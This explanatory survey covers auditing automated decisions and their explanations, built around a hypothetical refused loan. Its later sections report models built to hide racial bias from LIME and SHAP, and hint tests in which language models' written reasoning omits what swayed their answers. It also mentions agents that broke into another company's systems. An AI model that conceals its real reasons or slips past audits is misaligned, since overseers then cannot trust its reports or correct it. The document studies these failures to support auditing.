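# Auditing machine-generated recommendations and explanations for reasoning errors

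## What is being audited, and what counts as a reasoning error?

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and online platforms use software that proposes decisions about people, such as a diagnosis, a loan refusal, a cut in benefits or the closure of an account. The software often gives reasons too. An audit of such a system is an organised check of both the recommendation, which is the output that proposes a decision or action, and the explanation, which is any reasons shown with it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes much the same distinction. For a loan application, the output is an approval or a denial, and the explanation is the evidence, support or reasoning that goes with it.

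The software comes in two main kinds. A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about a case, such as income or blood pressure, and outputs a number. The organisation picks a cut-off and acts on whether the number is above or below it. The model gives no reasons for the number, so someone has to derive them, usually by working out how much each fact changed it. A language model, an AI system trained to produce text, takes in documents and questions in ordinary language and outputs advice with written reasons, often as step-by-step text (a chain of thought) before the answer. Getting these reasons takes no separate step, but the model can write a plausible case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. An organisation can also combine the two, using a scoring model to produce the number and a language model to write the explanation.

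### Four questions that come apart

An auditor can ask four things about any of these outputs:

- Is the recommendation right?
- Do the stated reasons support it?
- Are the factual claims in the reasons true, and can someone trace them to a source?
- Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what actually produced the recommendation?

It is tempting to treat these as one question. But any of them can get the answer "no" while the other three get "yes".

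A recommendation can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sound, because good reasons make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For example, a clinic's software recommends treatment for pneumonia and cites a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray. All three are in the record, together they suggest pneumonia, and the software did rely on them, but the patient turns out to have a tumour.

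Suppose a lender's model refuses a man with three unpaid loans, and the stated reason is that he applied on a Sunday. He did apply on a Sunday, the model does mark down Sunday applications, and refusing him was correct, but the day he applied has no bearing on whether he will repay. Another lender's model refuses a woman, and the stated reason is that she earns $1,000 a month when the minimum is $2,500. She actually earns $1,900. The claim about her income is false, but the refusal is correct, the reason would support it if true, and the model did use the $1,000 figure.

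An unfaithful explanation is harder to spot, since everything it says may be true. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" and points to a shadow in the left lung on an X-ray. The shadow is there and the diagnosis is right, but the model would have given the same answer without the X-ray, because the wording of the question revealed it. Real systems do this. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test set of questions about brain scans, cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which leading models kept 70 to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions after the images were removed. In one case from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), the experimenters removed the picture and shuffled the answer options, and most models still gave a diagnosis, often the same rare muscle and skin disease.

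A correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models and found flaws behind 50 to 69% of the correct answers. Those percentages should not be carried over to the best current models, which are far stronger. The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In an example from *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly names the book series *Animorphs* after deciding that a phrase "reminds" it of one of the books. The model never checks this association, which already assumes the answer.

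### A refused loan

A hypothetical applicant, Marta Lind, asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's written policy for loans of that size requires an income of at least $2,500 a month and debt payments of no more than 40% of income. The bank also uses a scoring model bought from a software firm that does not disclose how the model works. It is a simple points system in which a higher score means more risk, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 60. Lind scores 71, so the bank refuses her and tells her in writing that the reasons are low income and high debt.

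Both are stock reasons. The sample refusal notices for US lenders in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Appendix C to Part 1002* include tick-boxes for income too low for the credit requested and for excessive obligations in relation to income. The loan officer who signs off on the refusal sees something fuller, a paragraph from a language model:

> The applicant earns $2,000 a month, which is below the minimum. She pays $700 a month on existing debts. This is 35% of her income and therefore too high. Borrowers with debts like these usually miss a payment in the first year. Refuse.

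There are four reasoning errors here, each of a different type.

The $2,000 income figure is a false premise. Lind earns $3,000 from two jobs, but the software picked up the payslips from only one. The step from $2,000 to "below the minimum" is sound, so a reader who checks only the logic will miss the problem.

The remark about her debts contains an invalid step. By the bank's figures, her debts take 35% of her income, which is under the 40% limit, so the conclusion does not follow. Those figures are also wrong, and her debts actually take 23% of her income.

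The sentence about missed payments is an unsupported claim, because no record, study or figure from the bank's own loans backs it up. It might be true, but the auditor marks it because nobody can check it.

Readers cannot tell from the paragraph alone that it omits a factor. Every applicant starts at 39 points. Lind's four months at her present address added 18, the recorded income added 13, and her debts added 1. Her time at that address, the largest of these additions, appears in neither the paragraph nor the letter, even though the sample form has a box for "length of residence" and the CFPB tells lenders not to tick the nearest listed reason unless it is the factor they actually used.

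The refusal was wrong by the bank's own standard. With the correct income, the 13 points disappear, the score drops to 58, and Lind passes every test the bank has. Nobody will ever find out whether she would have repaid the loan. Any audit that counts "right" recommendations first has to choose a standard for them, such as the bank's own tests.

An explanation can also omit a fact that the model did not use. If Lind had a guarantor and the model did not factor this in, an explanation that left the guarantor out would be a faithful account of a poor decision. Omitting her address would make the explanation less faithful, because the address did affect the decision.

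Researchers classify reasoning errors in different ways. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for a reasoning step into groundedness (it agrees with the information given), validity (it contains no error of inference), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it helps to reach the correct answer). One sentence can fail several of these criteria. "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question gives 1955 as the year, and invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Yuan and colleagues divide logical errors more finely, listing circular reasoning, contradiction and overgeneralisation separately. Lind's list of four errors is coarser, but a loan officer could use it.

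False premises need particular scrutiny because the reasoning built on them can look flawless. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two language models from one provider on a medical question. Their explanations have the same length, form and confidence, but differ on a single anatomical fact that decides the answer. The study reports that wrong answers from the models it tested typically look like this. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) altered a value or an assumption in 30 mechanics problems so that no solution could exist. Three recent models, given no warning, failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. Irrelevant material also causes errors. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave 38 models tasks from a graduate economics exam, adding a red herring cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49% but left the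 form of the responses intact.

Unsupported claims can be as polished as supported ones. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about a photograph of a retina without supplying the photograph. The model described tiny haemorrhages and their locations in enough detail for a convincing diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A plausible explanation is one that sounds convincing to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that plausibility should be kept separate from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons. If a prediction that a defendant will reoffend comes with persuasive but unfaithful reasons, a judge may take them for the model's real ones and think they understand the prediction better than they do.

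Their argument implies that nobody can establish faithfulness by reading an explanation and finding it sensible. Readers need the explanation because they don't already know how the model works, so they can only report whether it convinces them. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

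That imaginary system would do very well on what *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) calls error verifiability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Error verifiability is different from faithfulness, but it is useful, and perhaps the most useful property for a busy loan officer.

A faithful explanation can also be an accurate report of bad reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, therefore want researchers to test separately whether a model relied on its written steps and whether those steps are sound. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that plausibility depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may persuade a patient even when a doctor sees the flaw. They regard language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably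 faithful, and considerable experimental work supports this view. Researchers cannot currently measure faithfulness directly, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

### Who audits, and what each can see

At least five parties might check Lind's refusal, and they see different things.

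| Who | What they can see in Lind's case |
|---|---|
| Developer of the scoring model | The points for each item, the training data and test results, but not Lind's file unless the bank sends it |
| The bank | Lind's file, her score, its own logs and the instructions it gave the language model |
| The loan officer | The score and the paragraph, and the file if there is time to open it |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the bank and the developer agree to show, or the law compels them to |
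| Lind | The letter and her own payslips |

Lind could spot the false premise immediately if someone showed her the figure, but the letter does not have to include it. Under the CFPB's guidance, a lender must list the factors it used but does not have to describe how or why they counted against the applicant. Only the developer can immediately see that her address mattered most.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies audits by the access auditors have. Black-box access lets them feed in inputs and study the outputs, white-box access lets them inspect everything inside the model, and grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and internal test results. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) apply these categories to a hypothetical incident in which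 a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can replay events from its logs and retrieved documents but cannot inspect the model. The model's owner can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause by probing the model with inputs, and reaches a much less certain conclusion.

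The people with access are mostly insiders, and nearly 75% of the audits reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) took an internal approach. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not find internal audits very credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence from self-review up to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited organisation and has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall short of that top grade because the audited organisation pays for them.

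Auditors may get little access even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Companies resist wider access, citing trade secrecy and privacy, but there may be some room to negotiate. In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in measuring a gap in how a model treated two groups. Internal access was decisive, however, for detecting a developer passing off a model's response to one input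 as its response to another.

People affected by a system can occasionally get more information about it themselves. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) examined Uber's pay and pricing without the company's consent, using data that drivers had requested under their legal rights of access.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the trouble with accuracy

Lind's loan officer is a reviewer, someone who sees a recommendation and may accept or override it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the research on how well people do this. Reviewers can fail in two ways.

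| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Reviewer rejects | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection: the error is caught |

The officer who signs Lind's refusal belongs in the top right. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output and check it too little.

The share of final decisions that a reviewer gets right can completely hide over-reliance on wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 reported this figure. Suppose the bank's system is right 90% of the time and an officer handles 1,000 applications. If the officer accepts every recommendation, 900 decisions are right and none of the 100 errors are caught. A colleague who opens every file catches 60 of the errors but also overturns 60 sound recommendations, and so also gets 900 right (840 plus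 60). Both are 90% accurate, but the officer over-relied on all of the wrong advice and the colleague on 40% of it.

How often a reviewer accepts a system's advice does not determine how accurate the final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer who accepts two-thirds of its advice. All the final decisions are right if the reviewer rejects only wrong advice, but only a third are right if the reviewer rejects only right advice. An auditor therefore has to know which recommendations were wrong and check whether the reviewer accepted or rejected them.

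Even the two-by-two table omits what a person would have decided without the advice. An officer who would have refused Lind without any software still counts as over-reliant. In most of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants therefore make a decision before they see the advice.

The two failures rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) notes that a community health worker who rejects correct advice falls back on training and supervisors, while one who accepts wrong advice may give the wrong dose. In lending, the two failures also harm different people. If the officer wrongly overrides a refusal, the bank may lose money and will see the loss in its accounts. If the officer wrongly accepts a refusal, the harm falls on Lind and will never appear in the bank's repayment figures.

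## Do feature scores and "what if" explanations show what a scoring model relied on?

The points table for Marta Lind's loan shows that her short time at her address raised her score more than her income or debts did. Many newer scoring models have no such table, because they combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow. Feature attribution, the usual tool for working out which inputs mattered, gives each input a number for its share in the output. Another tool is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the recommendation to change.

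### Sharing out a score with SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, with the model's inputs as the players. Suppose Lind's bank switches to a machine-learning model that uses income and debt to estimate the risk of default (failure to repay). When the bank knows neither figure, the estimate is 0.20. Lind's recorded income alone raises it to 0.30, her debts alone to 0.40, and the two together to 0.60. SHAP divides the rise of 0.40 between the two inputs. Each adds more when the other is already known, so SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added.

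| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income therefore gets 0.15 and debt gets 0.25, which sum to 0.40. The same rule applies to more inputs, but ten inputs have 3.6 million possible orders, so the software usually samples the orders or uses a mathematical shortcut.

A real model cannot run with income left blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants, who form the baseline. The 0.20 above is the model's estimate for an ordinary applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares Lind with a borrower who earns far more but owes almost as much, and whose estimated risk is 0.10. Swapping in Lind's income raises that borrower's risk to 0.45, swapping in her debts raises it only to 0.15, and swapping in both gives 0.60 again. Income now gets 0.40 and debt 0.10. The main reason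 for refusing Lind has switched from debt to income, although neither she nor the model has changed.

The same thing can happen with Lind's points. The figures of 18 for address and 13 for income compare her with someone who gets no points for either. If a typical applicant gets 10 points for address and none for income, she is only 8 points worse than typical on address but 13 points worse on income, so income becomes the main reason.

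These answers differ because each is based on a different comparison, and none of them is wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the Shapley rule does not determine which reference applicant a lender should use. An auditor therefore can't interpret SHAP scores without knowing the baseline.

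The scores also depend on how the software fills in missing values. If it draws them from any applicant, it may create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. If it draws them only from applicants who resemble the real one, it spreads credit among features that tend to go together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which a feature the model never uses gets as much credit as one it does use. If people who move often also tend to earn less, a model that uses only income could appear to penalise moving. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favours the first approach for loan applicants who want to know what directly affects their chances, even though it runs the model on unrealistic cases.

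The format of the data can also change how important a feature looks. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping ages into bands can make age look more or less important. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the model fixed and compared explanations before and after banding one feature. In 45 to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP scores changed a lot but the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed, which suggests that it is safer to rely on than the scores.

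### LIME, heat maps and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one case with a simple formula. It makes many altered copies of Lind's application, runs the model on each, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. It then fits the formula, usually a weighted sum, by minimizing the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the model's. The weights in the formula are the explanation. Someone has to decide what counts as "close" and how simple the formula should be, and different choices can produce different weights.

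SHAP divides among Lind's features the difference between the model's output for her and a baseline output, whereas LIME estimates how much the output changes when those features change slightly. If her income is far below average but a few hundred dollars more would not change the output, income can get a large SHAP value and a LIME weight near zero.

For images, the inputs are pixels, and the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence on the output. The simplest kind uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along a path from a baseline image, often a blank one, to the real image. Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer and produces a coarser map of regions.

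Counterfactual software searches for a small change that would reverse the decision. In Lind's original points system, the correct income would have brought her score below the cut-off of 60. A long enough stay at her address would also have done so, lowering the score from 71 to 53. Removing the single point for debts would have lowered it only to 70. The bank can therefore truthfully cite either her income or her address in the explanation it sends her. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can use this freedom to leave out a sensitive feature.

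### Testing the explanations

An auditor rarely has a known correct explanation to compare these results with, so the tests are indirect. The simplest test is to delete or alter the top-ranked inputs and see whether the output changes. An explanation that ranked debts first in Lind's points system would fail, since removing them changes the score by 1 while removing her address changes it by 18. A reverse version starts from a blank input and adds the top-ranked parts back. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites work by Nielsen and colleagues in which methods that did well on one version did poorly on the other, although the two ought to agree.

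Removing a patch from an image produces an input unlike those the model was trained on, so the output may change simply because the image is unusual. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without the removed inputs, but they need the means to do so, and the results then describe a new model. The choice of alteration can also predetermine the result. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, note that with a suitable choice the test simply reproduces SHAP or LIME and so gives that method a perfect score.

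Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps reflect what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. A map of what the model has learned should then change drastically. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change this way. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same however many layers were randomized, and so did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

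In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so there was nothing real to learn, and trained models to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the original picture after several of the model's layers were randomised, but the map no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for or against the answer. Visual inspection is therefore a poor way to judge a heat map.

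Later work has complicated the verdict on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The paper still accepts the principle that a map which does not depend on the model cannot explain it. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one kind of map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity to the original after the model was fully randomised, but the overlap between the most highlighted tenth of each map was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Two other methods in the same study did well in tests that altered the inputs, but on some measures their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised.

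Newer methods can still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced a method whose maps scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures of similarity after the model's last three layers were randomised, though a third measure did show a change. A method that passes the test could still highlight the wrong pixels, because the test only shows that its maps depend on the model.

### When methods disagree

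An auditor could also run several methods on the same case, but they may disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal, in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

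The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions of a picture almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking individual pixels. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

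Feature-scoring methods still often disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them rather differently. Home ownership came first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. Such a difference would matter a great deal for a letter like Lind's, which has room for only a few reasons.

Better software won't remove all disagreements between attribution methods. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of them to different choices of baseline and of what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. They propose a checklist of ten things that anyone publishing such scores should disclose. This would help an auditor see why two methods differ, but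 someone would still have to decide which comparison suits the case. Two methods that agree can also both be wrong, since they can share a weakness.

### Planting a known fault

Researchers can make up for the lack of a correct answer by building a model with a known fault. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the experimenter adds a small white square to the top-left corner of every training picture of a car and no picture of a cat. The model learns to treat the square as a sign of a car. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heat map fell on it 96% of the time for a gradient method and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, where its absence could still affect the answer, the brightest point fell in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient method and 92% for Grad-CAM.

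The approach has also worked on sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading patterns in training recordings, and the models learned four of them. The paper's method clearly identified three of these and raised no false alarms, but it described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

These are good results, but a white square in a corner is about the easiest fault of this kind to detect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that the highlighted areas in photographs of faces moved from the lower face to the hair when a misleading link with gender was weakened. On chest X-rays the highlighting was more spread out, and so harder to read. Outside an experiment, the auditor doesn't know what the shortcut is. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses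 this by grouping maps by recurring patterns, which lets a person look for shortcuts that nobody suspected.

### Models built to deceive

A dishonest developer could hide what a model relies on from both LIME and SHAP, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods run the model on artificially altered cases, which differ enough from real ones for a program to tell them apart. The researchers built models that decided real cases by race or gender alone but used something harmless for cases that looked artificial, so the explanations described the harmless behavior.

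They tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy first in every held-out case in the first two datasets and in 91% of the loan cases. SHAP was harder to fool. One decoy pushed race or gender out of first place in 84 to 100% of cases, but two decoys did so in only 67% of the defendant cases and 71% of the community cases. The models built to fool LIME always gave the same answer as the openly biased model, but those built to fool SHAP did so in only 75 to 91% of cases.

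Rawal and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 and tested a defence called AXE, which avoids artificial cases. It finds real cases with similar values on the features that an explanation ranks highest, then checks how well the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the false ones in all ten set-ups. Of two standard tests that alter the inputs, one failed in three set-ups and the other in seven.

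This is progress, but AXE could also give a high score to a feature that merely correlates with race, because that feature would predict the output too. More generally, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that developers can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model directly. An auditor who suspects bad faith therefore needs white-box access.

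### Are these the real reasons?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to LIME, SHAP and similar methods even when everyone is honest. They argue that if a simplified stand-in always matched the model, nobody would need the model. The two must therefore sometimes disagree, and people who act on the explanation may then make mistakes. In their hypothetical law school example, the stand-in predicts that an applicant with an excellent test score of 175 would be admitted with a grade average of about 3.0, but the real model requires at least 3.4.

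Babic and Cohen compare explanation software to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he lacked one. The clerk might equally have noticed that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere. They suggest using models simple enough to read directly, but admit that these can be less accurate. Their simple law-school model makes nine mistakes on 150 applicants, while a neural network makes six.

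The comparison with the clerk is partly unfair, because the clerk can only look at decisions already made, while software can change the T-shirt and run the model again. If the output stays the same, the T-shirt did not matter in that case. The 0.15 and 0.25 in Lind's example are likewise averages of changes in the model's own output, so they accurately describe the model, given the baseline. The objection is stronger against versions of SHAP that credit features the model never uses, and against anyone who presents a rough local formula as the general rule.

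The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank need only give legitimate reasons that fit the facts, whether or not those reasons caused the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the one that actually led to the decision. The US rule that lenders must name the factors they actually used supports their view. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that, for credit scores, the official interpretation also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.

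*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that after-the-fact explanations cannot support a genuine challenge to a decision because they have no formal relationship to the process behind it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues, by contrast, that scientific models also simplify and are still useful if people state their limits and test their predictions.

The defence is more convincing, at least for explanations that point to something suspicious. If SHAP ranked Lind's address first, the bank could rerun her application with a longer stay at that address. A large drop in the score would give her grounds for a challenge, even if the SHAP calculation was rough. An innocent-looking explanation deserves much less weight, because Slack and colleagues' racist models also produced innocent-looking explanations.

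### What a faithful explanation leaves open

A perfectly faithful explanation of Lind's score would attribute 13 points to low income, even though the income figure is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) finds counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people test a limited number of their own. Lind could then enter her real income and see that she would have passed.

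Feature scores also describe the model rather than the world, and Sarpong and Commey warn against reading them as causal effects. The 0.15 for income does not mean a pay rise would make Lind 15 percentage points less likely to default. Scores for groups of related inputs can also be vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a high score for a group of credit-card inputs doesn't show whether the problem is a large balance or a low credit limit.

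No attribution method can show whether a factor ought to count. SHAP could confirm that Lind's short time at her address counted against her, but whether a bank should penalise people for having moved recently depends on how well a recent move predicts repayment, whom the penalty disadvantages and what the law allows.

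## Is a language model's written reasoning a true account of how it reached its answer?

Suppose Marta Lind's bank replaces the scoring model with a language model, which writes several steps about her income and debts and then recommends refusal. Those steps may have led to the recommendation, or something else in her file may have led to it and the model wrote the steps to justify it. To find out which, researchers change something, such as the question or the steps, and see whether the answer changes.

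### The hint test

In a hint test, the auditor asks a model each question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint that suggests an answer. The hint is usually wrong, and might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model picks A without the hint and B with it, the auditor assumes the model followed the hint and checks whether its written reasoning acknowledges this.

Suppose an auditor tries this on 1,000 questions with four options each, always hinting at an option the model did not pick the first time. The model keeps its original answer on 700 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 240 and to some other answer on 60. The reasoning acknowledges the hint in 96 of the 240. The model therefore followed the hint on 24% of questions and disclosed it in 40% of those cases.

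The 40% is probably a little low, because models can answer the same question differently on different tries. The other 60 switches went to two options that nobody had suggested, about 30 each, so about 30 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. If none of those 30 mention the hint, the disclosure rate among the remaining 210 is 46%. Chance also affects real experiments. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) collected problems that small models got wrong without a hint and right with one. On another try without the hint, the models solved 59% of them.

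Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, which cut accuracy by as much as 36%, and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic reports that the unfaithful reasoning was substantially longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

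### Disclosure in newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. The written hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation.

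Young also scored the same reasoning with a keyword search and used three other language models for unclear cases. The two methods often disagreed.

| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by keyword search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
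| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the most disclosed hint according to the keyword search but the second least disclosed according to Claude. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can note that a professor favours B and then give an argument for B that seems to stand on its own. An auditor has to decide in advance whether that counts as disclosure.

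The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the 2025 experiment, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser definition of disclosure explain the gap. The test also yields few cases to examine when a model rarely follows hints, as with some newer models.

Reasoning models usually write a long draft and then a shorter answer for the user. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer must omit most of the draft. But whatever the reason for the omission, a loan officer who sees only the answer would not learn about the hint.

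All these hints pointed to wrong answers, so the results may overstate how often models disclose hints. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of that gap may not be a failure to disclose, because a hint has no influence if the model can solve the puzzle without it.

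### Telling models to report hints

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested the simple remedy of telling a model to mention anything that might sway it. The test covered 11 models from several developers and again used wrong hints. When simply told to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials on average, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. Telling them as well that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the average only to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

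The 20.7% is not comparable with Young's 69.7%, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. A more useful figure from Mehta's breakdown of outcomes is that models picked the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 of the 3,819 trials that did not tell them to report hints, or 10%. Even that may be too high, since Mehta did not first ask the questions without hints, and the models might have picked some of those wrong answers anyway.

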